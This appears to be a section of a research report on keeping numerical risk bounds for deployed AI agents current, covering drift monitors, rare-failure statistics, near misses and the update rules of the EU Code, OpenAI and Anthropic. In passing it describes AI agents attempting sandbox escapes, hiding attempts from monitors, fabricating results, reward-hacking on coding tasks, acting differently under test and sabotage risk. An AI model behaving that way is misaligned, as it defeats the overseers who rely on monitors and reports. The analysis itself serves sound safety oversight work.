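### Monitors for harmful change

A company can also use a confidence sequence to detect whether its system has become worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed such a monitor to ignore harmless changes in the data. Before release, the analyst calculates an upper bound on the model's error rate from a sample with known correct answers. After release, the analyst keeps a running lower bound on the error rate in use. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. For example, if the upper bound is 8 percent and the tolerance is 5 points, an alarm means that the lower bound is above 13 percent.

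In one test, a model read handwritten digits that the researchers had distorted in several ways. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10-point tolerance, although this was arguably the mildest distortion to a human eye. A monitor that flagged any change in the images would have raised unnecessary alarms about the other distortions.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that raises alarms faster by tracking the pattern of errors. The method ranks each new error by size among the errors from before release. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler who bets on unusual ranks can't expect to profit. The method also adjusts to mild changes in the inputs, such as a hospital's patients becoming younger. A second monitor that tracks only the inputs helps explain an alarm. If the inputs look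 normal but the errors don't, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed.

Both methods need the correct answer for each case they use, and someone usually has to judge each output of a language model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues reduce that work by letting a second model label most cases (*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, 2026). They use a small sample with true labels to correct for the second model's bias, so the limit on false alarms holds even if that model labels poorly.

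In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) consider a company that keeps replacing parts of a service that answers questions from retrieved documents. The service returns a set of possible answers, and the company certifies a limit on how often the set will omit the right one. After each change, it recertifies the limit with fresh labelled questions. If each of 100 independent certificates had a 5 percent chance of being wrong, there would be a 99.4 percent chance that at least one was wrong. Dubey and Huo therefore divide one error allowance among all the certificates and run a single bet across every version without resetting it.

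| Monitor | Tested on | Labels needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podkopaev and Ramdas | Simulated data and image classifiers | True labels, possibly delayed | Separated harmful distortions from harmless ones |
| Prinster and colleagues | Tabular data and images | True labels | On medical spending data, an alarm after 116 cases, against 537 for Podkopaev and Ramdas' method |
| Zhang and colleagues | Images, telecommunications and a small language model answering questions | At each step, 1 true label and 15 unlabelled cases | For the language model, errors passed the limit at step 280; an alarm came at about step 500, against 530 with true labels alone |
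| Dubey and Huo | Replayed answers from the language model Qwen2.5 | A checked answer for every question the monitor bets on | Alarms within 5,000 questions in all 210 harmful runs and in none of 222 others |

The results with language models are encouraging, but the tasks were questions with known answers, which are much easier to grade than an agent's work. Dubey and Huo also show the effect of changing the model. With 100 fresh labelled questions and a target miss rate of 10 percent, the operator could certify only 17.5 percent. Reusing the old model's calibration would have avoided the labelling, but when the new model was weaker, its miss rate rose to 15.4 percent, compared with 8.9 percent with fresh calibration.

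Monitors that need no labels during use are cheaper but less reliable. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, monitored signals such as an agent's uncertainty and its sequence of actions. A simple check for completion caught all seven cases in which an agent silently gave up, but the monitors caught only one of three in which it made up a result. For some tasks, ordinary code can do better. Dubey suggests using it to recalculate an agent's stated total from the results its tools returned, which the invoice company could do for every payment.

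Automatic judges also miss failures. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) monitored conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. They used Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize unsafe content, and it caught fewer than 80 percent of the unsafe conversations.

These monitoring methods mostly limit false alarms, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet that requirement perfectly. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't establish a bound on the risk. To claim that the risk is low, the company still needs the upper end of a confidence sequence and good evidence that it detects the kinds of failure it counts.

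### Events too rare to count

The experiments above involved error rates of several percent. Catastrophic failures are so rare that even a large relative increase in their rate is tiny in absolute terms. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay before an alarm grows as the harmful increase gets smaller.

Suppose customers give an AI agent one million tasks a month, and the rate of a severe failure rises from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ per task. The expected wait for a failure falls from ten months to one. Yet the chance of seeing none in the first month after the rise is

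$$e^{-1} \approx 0.37$$

At the new rate, the chance of two clean months in a row is 14 percent, and of three, 5 percent. At the old rate, 90 percent of months would be clean. A clean month is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely at the old rate as at the new one, and the company could go a quarter without noticing that the risk is ten times as high.

Changing the alarm rule doesn't remove the difficulty. An alarm after any single failure would go off about once every ten months even if the failure rate had not risen. If the company waits for two failures in the same month, false alarms become very rare, but the rule has only a 26 percent chance of detecting the rise in any given month, and by the time it does, two severe failures have occurred.

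A running average responds even more slowly because it includes the months before the rate rose. If the system ran for ten months at the old rate, the average after one month at the new rate is only $1.8 \times 10^{-7}$. With a limit of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, the average would take eight months at the new rate to reach the limit, even if the company knew the exact rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any test detects a rise. This keeps old data from masking the change but makes repeated false alarms unavoidable, so the method can guarantee only a minimum average time between them.

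Supporting a bound with clean data takes even longer than detecting a rise. An ordinary 95 percent bound of $10^{-7}$ needs 30 million clean tasks, or 30 months. With the betting construction, it needs 60 months. The model, its tools and its users would all have to stay the same for that time, and few AI systems go that long without a major change.

### Near misses

Companies can learn faster from events that come before a severe failure, such as an escape attempt that the sandbox stops or a forged invoice that the clerk catches. Suppose such near misses occur in 1 of every 10,000 tasks and 1 in 1,000 of them becomes a severe failure, which gives the rate of $10^{-7}$ above. Staff would then see about 100 near misses a month, or about three a day. If the near-miss rate rises tenfold, they will see more than 30 a day. Even a rise to 130 a month would be suspicious, because chance usually changes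 the monthly count by only about 10.

Near misses are much less useful for lowering the bound. Suppose 10 million tasks produce 1,000 near misses and no severe failures. The company can be 95 percent confident that at most 3 in 1,000 near misses become severe, so the bound on severe failures is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{3}{1{,}000} = \frac{3}{10{,}000{,}000}$$

The company would have got the same bound by ignoring the near misses and counting clean tasks. To lower the bound, it needs separate evidence about how often near misses become severe. If staff stage 30,000 near misses in a test copy of the system and the safeguards stop every one, at most 1 in 10,000 gets through and the bound falls to $10^{-8}$. This bound is reliable only to the extent that the staged near misses resemble real ones.

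Near misses predict severe failures only while the relationship between the two stays the same. The number of recorded near misses may rise because the monitor has improved, or fall because the model has learned to hide its attempts. Some severe failures have no near misses. For example, the coding agent with a database password could damage the database without trying to escape.

Minor misbehavior in one setting can also be a poor guide to serious misbehavior in another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to misbehave more widely. Further safety training made its answers to chat questions look good, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. A company that counted only bad chats would have wrongly concluded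 that the training had solved the problem.

### Rerunning a full quantitative model

A full analysis represents each step between the hazard and the harm, so an analyst can use a near miss to update the step it concerns. One example is the framework that Wisakanto and colleagues propose, in which assessors estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk in broad bands and combine all the assessed risks in a report card. They use theoretical models to identify possible paths to harm, and take evidence about those paths from tests, study of the system's internal workings and earlier deployments of comparable systems. They also draw on expert judgment and on other assessments, such as benchmarks and red teaming. They record their estimates and reasons in a workbook.

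Such a model can support a different decision than a bound would. For example, the coding agent's risk of damaging the customer database had a bound of 0.01 a year and a limit of 0.05. Suppose the company's best guess is that 1 in 200 escape attempts succeeds and the monitor misses 1 in 50 successful escapes, and the agent then makes three escape attempts in a month, during 2,500 tasks.

| | Full model, best guesses | Bound, pessimistic values |
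|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Escape attempts per task | 3 in 2,500 | 7.75 in 2,500 |
| Attempts that succeed | 1 in 200 | 1 in 50 |
| Successful escapes that the monitor misses | 1 in 50 | 1 in 20 |
| Damaging events per year | 0.0036 | 0.155 |

The full model's estimate is far below the limit, so a manager with only that model might let the agent continue. The bound is about three times the limit. The estimate depends on the sandbox and the monitor working as well against these attempts as against those in the tests, and the company has reason to doubt this now that the agent has suddenly started trying to escape. A good full analysis would include this doubt as a wide range around the estimate, and the top of the range might well exceed the limit.

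The calculation takes a computer seconds, so almost all the work of rerunning it is in updating the inputs. Updating the number of tasks takes almost no work. If the model version changed, the company would have to repeat its 15,000 realistic test tasks, 150 escape tests and 60 simulated escapes. A new tool takes more work because it may open paths that the analysis doesn't contain, and experts have to find them before anyone can estimate their probabilities. Broad bands reduce the work, but like verbal ratings they can hide a gradual rise.

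Analysts can also check whether a full model still fits what happens in use. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) presents a method for comparing a model's predictions with events as they occur. The method remains valid however often the analyst looks, and it doesn't require the real process to stay the same over time. If the company's model predicts that 2 percent of the invoice agent's drafts will need correction and the clerk corrects 5 percent, such a test would soon reveal the error. It would reveal little about steps that almost never happen, which usually include the last steps in a model of catastrophe.

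Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and breakers, but Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered, and rerunning the analysis with new numbers doesn't add those failures to it.

### What defeats both approaches

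Clean records and quantitative models both describe the system that produced the data. If that system learns during use, the description goes out of date even if no one releases a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that adjusts its weights whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. Many users who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less, and its original test results no longer apply. Continuous testing could make the problem worse, because the assistant would also learn from the tests.

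In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that frontier models did not yet learn in this way at scale. Simpler changes are already common. A model that stores notes or retrieves documents can behave differently a month later even if its weights haven't changed. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) therefore lists drift in memory and retrieved material among the things to monitor in agents, along with changes to tools and workload. Suppliers can also update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

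The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests *drift bounds*, which would require a new evaluation once a model had moved too far from the version that evaluators tested. It is hard to choose what to measure. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice of which three quarters was subtly harmful, and compared it with a version trained only on correct advice. The test measured whether the model would turn down more resources or influence than its task required. The two versions answered almost identically when they reasoned first, but with reasoning off, the version trained on mostly harmful advice gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. A drift bound based on the usual setting, with reasoning on, would have missed this change, although readings of the model's internal state showed it. Even when answers change, Kaplan's tests can reliably detect only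 shifts of about 2.5 to 23 percentage points, which is far too coarse to measure a rate of one in a million.

Some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Kaplan found no sign that this affected the results but could not rule it out. The questions that looked most like tests showed at least as much drift as the others. Data from real use avoid part of this problem. However, a model that waits for a rare opportunity to cause harm would also have a clean record in real use until that opportunity came, and a quantitative risk estimate based on that record would be too low.

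A risk can jump suddenly when people adapt. Suppose 100 of the million monthly tasks are attempts at misuse and 1 in 1,000 of these succeeds, which again gives a rate of $10^{-7}$ per task. If somebody then publishes a method that works 1 time in 10, the rate can rise a hundredfold. The earlier months without a successful misuse were evidence only about the old methods. Statistical guarantees can also fail when people adapt. Schirmer and colleagues, for example, assume that the cases used to set their alarm threshold come from the same distribution as later use, but an attacker has good reason to send something different.

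When many customers use copies of one model, the number of clean tasks can also greatly overstate the evidence for safety. Suppose the customers run 1 million tasks a month, and each month there is a 1 percent chance that a supplier's update introduces a flaw that causes 10,000 wrong payments before anyone repairs it. The average is then 100 wrong payments a month, or 1 in 10,000 tasks, but the chance of a clean first year is still 89 percent. After 12 million clean tasks, the ordinary formula gives a bound of $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 400 times too low. Because the risk comes from monthly updates, the company has in effect only 12 observations, and these support only the claim that the monthly chance of such a flaw is below about 22 percent.

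Finally, the evidence may never reach the people or software that should act on it. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) documents 18 confirmed cases, across 11 groups of software projects for building AI systems, in which safety evidence or a positive detection was lost before the point of decision. The paper proposes planting a known test case wherever the software has changed, then checking that the detector receives it and that the system responds. Without such checks, lost data can look like an improvement, as it would if the coding agent's monitor stopped counting escape attempts.

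### Which evidence a bound can absorb as it arrives

A company can therefore keep some inputs current automatically, while others need new tests or a new argument.

| Evidence | Can the bound absorb it continuously? |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks | Yes, if more work doesn't weaken the safeguards |
| Common failures that people or software can recognize | Yes, with a confidence sequence, while the system and its use stay the same |
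| Near misses | Yes, as a warning of change; they lower the bound only with separate evidence of how often they become severe |
| Months without a severe failure | Yes, but too slowly to support a very low rate |
| A new model version, tool or permission | No, because the old record describes a different system |
| A new method of attack | No, because earlier attempts don't show how often it works |
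| A flaw shared by every copy | No, because the tasks no longer count as separate evidence |
| A gap in monitoring | No, because some of the evidence already absorbed may be wrong |

The first four rows cover most of the data that a deployment produces, so automatic updating is worth the effort. For a severe failure, though, these data mostly update the estimates for exposure and the early steps on the path to harm. The bound is usually low because of later steps, such as the sandbox holding or the clerk noticing a forgery, and the company has to keep testing those deliberately.

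A company that finds a gap in its monitoring also has to correct the bounds it calculated during the gap. If it discovers in June that its monitor stopped working in March, it can no longer count the tasks since then as incident-free. The bound returns to its March value at best, and the company has to review any decision that relied on a lower value.

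## Deciding when a bound must be recomputed

When new evidence arrives or a deployment changes, somebody has to decide quickly, often while the system is running, whether the existing bound can absorb the change or must be recomputed. They can make most of this decision by answering four questions in a fixed order.

### Four questions

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Has a validity condition failed? | Restore the condition or restrict use, then recompute | Go to question 2 |
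| 2. Does the change add a path to harm that the argument did not cover? | Keep the path closed until an analyst has bounded it | Go to question 3 |
| 3. With updated inputs, is the bound still below the limit by the required margin? | Go to question 4 | Reduce exposure, then recompute |
| 4. Could the small changes since the last full recomputation together use up the margin? | Allow no further changes until an analyst has recomputed | Absorb the change and record it |

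The order of the questions matters because updating a formula's inputs is useful only if the formula still describes the system. When the invoice company gave its agent a payment tool, an analyst who began with question 3 would have entered this year's number of invoices and got a reassuring answer. An analyst who can't tell whether a condition holds, perhaps because a week of logs is missing, should treat it as failed.

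A new path to harm can appear while every listed condition still holds. Suppose the invoice company lets its original agent, which has no payment tool, exchange emails with suppliers to settle queries. The clerk still checks every payment against the supplier's record, but a fraudster can now email the agent new bank details. If the agent saves them, a payment to the fraudster will match the record. Until the company has bounded this path, a person should approve every change the agent makes to a supplier's record. If the bound for this path is 0.02 large losses a year, the total bound rises from 0.01 to 0.03. That is still below the limit of 0.05, but the margin has fallen from a factor of five to about 1.7.

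Whether a margin of 1.7 is enough depends on what could happen before the next review. If the number of invoices could double in that time, the margin has to be at least two, and the highest bound the company can accept is 0.025. The company might meet that limit by having staff phone a supplier before anyone changes the supplier's bank details. If this cuts the bound on the new path to 0.005, the total is 0.015 and the agent can keep its email account.

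When a bound fails question 3 because of heavy use, a cap on use is a good temporary measure. At 6,000,000 invoices a year, the bound for the original agent was 0.06, and a cap of 2,500,000 would reduce it to 0.025. This works because the bound per invoice is still valid. If the answer to question 1 or 2 is yes, nobody knows the bound per invoice, so the company can't calculate a safe number of invoices. It has to remove the new access or put a person back in control.

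Question 4 is about changes too small to show up in any input. Suppose the bound is 0.015 and a supplier updates the model every month. After each update the company runs a short test, which could miss a rise in risk of up to 15 percent, and no test detects a rise. Four undetected rises of 15 percent would multiply the risk by 1.75 and put the bound at 0.026, above the 0.025 the company can accept. The company can therefore rely on the short test for three updates but must repeat its full tests at the fourth. If the short test could miss a doubling of risk, the company would need to repeat the full tests at the first update, and tests for rare failures are usually closer to that case. The company should compare each new version with the system as it was at the last full recomputation, which may differ greatly from last month's version.

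### What the EU Code requires

Measure 7.6 of the EU's Code of Practice sets out when a developer must update its *Model Report*, the document in which it justifies its claim that a model's systemic risks are acceptable. Samwald and colleagues require an update when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". They give five examples of such grounds:

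1. One of the conditions under which the developer said its justification would no longer hold has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
3. People's use of the model, or the systems they build it into, have changed materially or will do so.
4. A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
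5. Other developments suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate, such as much better test methods or evidence that the old tests were a poor guide to real use.

The first ground is the same as question 1, and the next two can lead to a yes on question 2 or a no on question 3. The last two can apply even when the system has not changed. The fourth can require a company to update its report after a near miss at a competitor with a similar model, if the company hears about it. None of the five explicitly covers an accumulation of small changes.

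The deadline depends on who caused the change. If the developer deliberately changes a model and markets the new version, it must finish both the update and the underlying risk assessment before release. For anything else, such as an incident or a new kind of use, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. Samwald and colleagues set fixed deadlines for reporting incidents to the AI Office. A developer has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. There is no fixed deadline for redoing a risk argument that an incident may have invalidated.

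In the meantime, if the risks aren't acceptable, or foreseeably soon won't be, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. This requirement is weakest while the developer suspects that its justification has failed but hasn't yet decided whether it has. A firmer rule would require the developer to restrict use as soon as the answer to question 1 or 2 is yes, until the new argument is ready.

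There is also a fixed date. For its most capable models on the market, a developer must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, unless one of three exemptions applies:

- The model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report or update.
- The developer will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

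An update has to use the results of a full risk assessment, although the developer needn't repeat the parts that are still appropriate. It also includes a log of what changed and why.

Samwald and colleagues expect developers to run lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, between full assessments, rather than repeat the full assessment after every change. Developers run these evaluations at *trigger points* that they choose and justify in advance. Trigger points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access, computing power per answer, or affordances. Depending on the results, a broader or full assessment may then be needed. Separately, a developer reviews its whole safety framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate.

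The Code places all these duties on the company that provides the model and none on the invoice company, which only uses it. The provider may never learn that the invoice company connected a payment tool, so the invoice company needs its own rule for when to recompute its bound.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic apply similar rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 follows Measure 7.6 closely, but several small differences in wording all give the company more room.

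| | EU Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Provide an updated report | Decide whether to update the report |
| No update needed if | Capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not *materially* changed |
| No update needed if | The developer *will* put a more capable model on the market within a month | OpenAI *plans* to release one within a month |
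| Incidents given as examples | Serious incidents and near misses, including those of similar models | A serious incident |
| Lighter evaluations | Developers will run them throughout the model's life | OpenAI may run them "from time to time" |

The second row matters most. Suppose OpenAI gave an unchanged model access to a new set of tools. This would change the model's affordances but not its capabilities, so OpenAI's wording would allow the exemption while the Code would not. OpenAI would still have to update the report if it had reasonable grounds to think the justification had been materially undermined, but that requires judgment, and the six-month date is useful mainly as a backstop when that judgment fails. The document is only a public summary of OpenAI's framework for the EU, so the full version may be closer to the Code.

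OpenAI uses the same document to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, but it promises to update Model Reports only for models subject to the EU's AI Act. Its promise to review the framework at least once every twelve months, and to publish any material changes within 30 days, covers both laws.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, instead requires a risk report every three to six months, whether or not the company has released a new model. Each report describes the company's models and practices on a *coverage date* up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic waits the full six months to publish its next report, the latest one can describe the company as it was seven months earlier.

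Between these reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis of a single model in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it determines that a model used only by its own staff could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment in high-stakes settings or from automated research, than the models it has already analyzed. In the second case, it has 30 days from that determination to publish. The Code has no equivalent deadline for internal models, since its rule about finishing before release applies only to changes that reach the market.

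The 30 days run from Anthropic's determination, which may come well after staff begin using the model. The rule sets a deadline for publication and doesn't require the company to restrict the model in the meantime. Both cases also start with a model, so if Anthropic weakened a safeguard or gave an existing model to a new group of users, it generally wouldn't have to report the change until the next regular report. The company has promised to discuss noteworthy departures from previously described safeguards in that report, including temporary ones. A reader who relied on the old report could therefore be wrong about the safeguards for months.

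Anthropic can also change the triggers. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and the fourth, in May, revised the rules for these analyses of single models.

### How long a bound stays out of date

Companies can review a bound on fixed dates, after particular events, or when a measurement passes a set level. A simple model shows how much the choice matters. Suppose changes that invalidate the bound arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, and the company reviews the bound every $T$ years. The chance that the bound is still good at time $t$ after a review is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Averaged over the whole interval, this gives

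$$\text{share of time out of date} = 1 - \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda T}$$

With four changes a year and a review every six months, $\lambda T$ is 2 and the bound is out of date 57 percent of the time. Reviewing every three months reduces this to 37 percent.

Suppose the company notices each change at once and takes four weeks to recompute the bound. With four changes a year, a recomputed bound stays current for 13 weeks on average, so the company lacks a current bound for about four weeks in every 17, or 24 percent of the time.

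| | 1 change a year | 4 changes a year | 12 changes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review every six months | 21 percent | 57 percent | 83 percent |
| Review every three months | 12 percent | 37 percent | 68 percent |
| Notice each change and recompute in four weeks | 7 percent | 24 percent | 48 percent |

These figures assume that changes arrive independently at a steady rate, that each one invalidates the bound, and that every review finds and fixes all the problems. The first two rows also assume that a review takes no time, which favors fixed dates. If a review takes four weeks and covers only the system as it was when the review began, the shares in those rows for four changes a year rise from 57 to 68 percent and from 37 to 54 percent. The last row assumes that the new bound covers any changes that arrive during the four weeks. If each of those changes needs a separate four weeks, the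 24 percent rises to about 26 percent.

While a bound is out of date, the system may still be safe, but the company no longer has an argument that it is. With event triggers, the company knows this and can restrict use for those four weeks. If it relied on fixed dates alone, it would keep using a bound that had failed weeks or months earlier.

The last column shows that at twelve changes a year, the bound is out of date about half the time even with perfect detection. But a company makes many of the changes itself. If three of every four are its own, and it recomputes the bound before releasing them, as the Code requires of model developers, only one change in four can make the bound out of date. At four changes a year, this reduces the share of time the bound is out of date from 24 percent to 7 percent. The company can also release several changes together and recompute once for all of them.

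Triggers based on measurements suit gradual changes. The coding agent's register had one, set at 4,000 tasks in a month. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had two, committing the company to a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in *effective compute* or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. Effective compute combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method, so doubling both would have been enough. Such triggers catch a series of small steps that would each look harmless alone. However, they respond only to what someone has chosen to measure, and a new tool would have affected neither of Anthropic's triggers.

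The three kinds of trigger fail in different ways, so a company should use event triggers for its own changes and for incidents, measurements for gradual growth, and dates for whatever the other two miss.

### What counts as a material change

Almost every rule above depends on a word that the developer interprets. Measure 7.6 applies when something has *materially* changed, and Anthropic's rule on analyses of public models applies when a new one is *significantly* more capable. The developer makes this judgment first, when answering yes could delay a release. Samwald and colleagues limit the developer's discretion by asking for "reasonable grounds", a test that an outsider can apply later. However, a developer that looks less carefully will again find fewer such grounds.

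A numerical threshold would help but would still require judgment, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. One way to cross it is for AI progress to reach double its normal rate. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, the company would look for roughly an 81-fold increase. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, which is a matter of opinion. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, and wrote that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

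For a numerical bound, the four questions give a workable definition of a material change. A change is material if it breaks a validity condition, opens a new path to harm, or leaves less than the required margin when added to all changes since the last full recomputation. The company can write this definition down before it knows which changes are coming. If the rating is only verbal, the developer should list in advance the changes that will always count as material, such as any new ability to spend money, run code outside a sandbox or act without human approval. This list will sometimes trigger an unnecessary review, but that takes less effort than arguing over each change when a release is waiting.

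The comparison also needs a fixed starting point. Anthropic measures "significantly more capable" against all the models whose risks it has analyzed in public, and an analysis in a *system card*, the document that accompanies a new model, is enough. If each new model gets a short analysis in its system card, the next model will be compared against it. Five modest increases in capability could then add up to a large one without any of them being significant. The regular risk reports should eventually cover the total increase, but the rule for single models may never apply.

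### The dispute over fixed dates

While the Code was still a draft, Microsoft objected to scheduled reporting. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, it argued that reports every six months on whether a developer's framework was adequate, and whether the developer had followed it, were "not risk-based". It expected the reports to divert safety engineers and researchers into "redundant documentation". Microsoft wanted developers to update their Model Reports when they judged that a major shift in a model's risk profile made it necessary. Its German subsidiary sent the paper to the federal economics ministry on February 10, 2025, according to the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

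Microsoft's complaint was about the second draft of the Code, which the AI Office published on December 19, 2024 (CCIA, *EU's GPAI Code*, 2024). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, criticized the same draft for reviving ideas that lawmakers had rejected, such as mandatory third-party assessment. The final Code requires the assessment of adequacy and adherence only every twelve months unless there are grounds for an earlier one, so Microsoft's complaint no longer applies to that duty. Its general concern still applies to the six-month update of Model Reports.

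Others in the industry complained more broadly about the burden. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft warned that some provisions would use up limited risk management resources without clear added value. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve European digital associations called the third draft's reporting duties too cumbersome. Bitkom (2025), a German digital association, objected that the assessment duties in the final Code were very extensive but vaguely worded. The objection about vagueness also applies to Microsoft's proposal, because "major shifts in a model's risk profile" is much vaguer than "every six months". By contrast, Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, judged that big companies could mostly comply with even that draft's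 most intensive requirements. That makes the burden bearable for them, but it doesn't show that scheduled reports are worth having.

Microsoft is right that a date has no connection with risk. A model that nobody has changed for six months may not need a new analysis, but a model that gained a payment tool yesterday needs a new analysis before its next scheduled review. Scheduled reviews would add little if developers noticed every important change and judged it honestly.

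Fixed dates are useful because developers won't always recompute a bound when a change invalidates it. Suppose a company recomputes promptly after every change it notices, but misses an average of one invalidating change a year. Without scheduled reviews, the chance that a missed change has invalidated the bound is 63 percent after one year and 86 percent after two, and it keeps rising. A thorough review every six months keeps that chance to an average of 21 percent. Outsiders can also easily see when a report is late, whereas only the developer knows whether it overlooked a major shift in risk. Anthropic has promised a report every three to six months, though no law requires that interval, which suggests that at least one developer finds such a schedule practical.

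The Code's first exemption partly meets the objection, since a developer with an unchanged model can skip the six-month update. Unfortunately, the exemption depends only on the model. Customers may have found riskier uses for it, a safeguard may have stopped working, or researchers may have published a new method of attack. The five grounds cover such changes if the developer notices them, but the main reason to set a date is to catch changes the developer hasn't noticed.

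It would be better to schedule a short check and require a full assessment only if that check finds a failure. Every six months, or more often for systems that change quickly, someone who didn't write the original argument would check each validity condition against the running system and go through the four questions. If nothing had failed, they would write up the result in a page or two. This would address most of Microsoft's complaint about redundant documents without exempting models whose surroundings had changed.

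### Reviewing too often, and never adding up

Frequent reviews can become a routine that people complete without looking hard for problems. Anthropic's first policy, for example, called for evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company extended the interval to six, explaining that the shorter schedule had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive tests and better methods. In its log of changes, Anthropic (2026) also disclosed that its latest evaluations at that time had finished three days late because staff were still refining how they drew out the model's abilities. Some earlier evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, though Anthropic didn't blame the schedule for that.

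This is a company's explanation for relaxing its own rule, so it deserves some suspicion. But the problem is real, because a bound based on a hurried capability test may be too low from the start. Anthropic made a similar tradeoff in July 2026 when it introduced the coverage date, accepting slightly older information so that staff wouldn't have to incorporate last-minute changes.

Frequent reviews can be better than infrequent ones even if each is less thorough. Suppose again that four invalidating changes occur each year, and that a thorough six-monthly review always finds an invalid bound. A quicker review every three months would still keep the bound current for more of the time unless it missed more than about 42 percent of invalid bounds. This comparison favors frequent checks of things that are quick to verify, such as permissions, task counts and whether the monitor is running. It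 is a weaker guide for capability tests, because a rushed evaluation could easily miss that much and a false result also gives people a reason to stop looking.

The opposite mistake is to approve many small changes and never add them up. In a large company the changes may come from different teams, none of which sees the others' decisions. Suppose the invoice company's sales staff bring in 30 percent more invoices, the software team gives the agent longer documents that raise its error rate by 20 percent, and a manager shortens the clerk's checks so that he misses 25 percent more of the bad drafts. Each team can truthfully report a small change. Together they multiply the risk by

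$$1.3 \times 1.2 \times 1.25 = 1.95$$

and a bound of 0.015 becomes about 0.029, beyond the 0.025 that the company can accept.

The remedy is to keep a running record of the changes that the company has accepted without recomputing the bound. Each line gives the change, the factor by which it could have raised the risk, and the product of all the factors since the last full recomputation. If nobody can estimate the factor for a change, the company should enter a pessimistic one. One person should keep the record and have the authority to refuse the next change when the product gets too high. The product can understate the total increase in risk if the changes make one another worse, as these three might for the clerk, so the company should test them together before relying on it.

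## Cases from 2026 in which the basis of a risk rating changed

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each found that their risk assessments relied on claims that were no longer true or never had been. In some cases the developer changed only the rating, and in others it redid part of the argument or restricted the model. Several of the failures had gone unnoticed for months.

### Anthropic's misalignment rating

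Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models" in its *Alignment Risk Update*, published on April 7, 2026. The hazard was sabotage inside an organization, as in the February report. Anthropic argued that the model was unlikely to attempt sabotage and that monitoring and security would probably stop it if it did.

Some of the support for this argument had already weakened. Anthropic gave less weight to the good record of earlier models because the jump in capability from Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than the jumps between previous releases. It also couldn't rule out any path to harm on the basis of limited permissions alone, since its staff used the model widely as an autonomous agent. The company had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it considered tolerable for this model but not for more capable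 ones. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that its testers had attacked only one key component of the system that monitors training. Its list of corrections included no change to the rating.

In June, the alignment risk rating appeared to rise because of an editing mistake. The summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 gave the risk as "low", while the body gave it as "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25. The rating did rise to "low" in the risk report of August 14.

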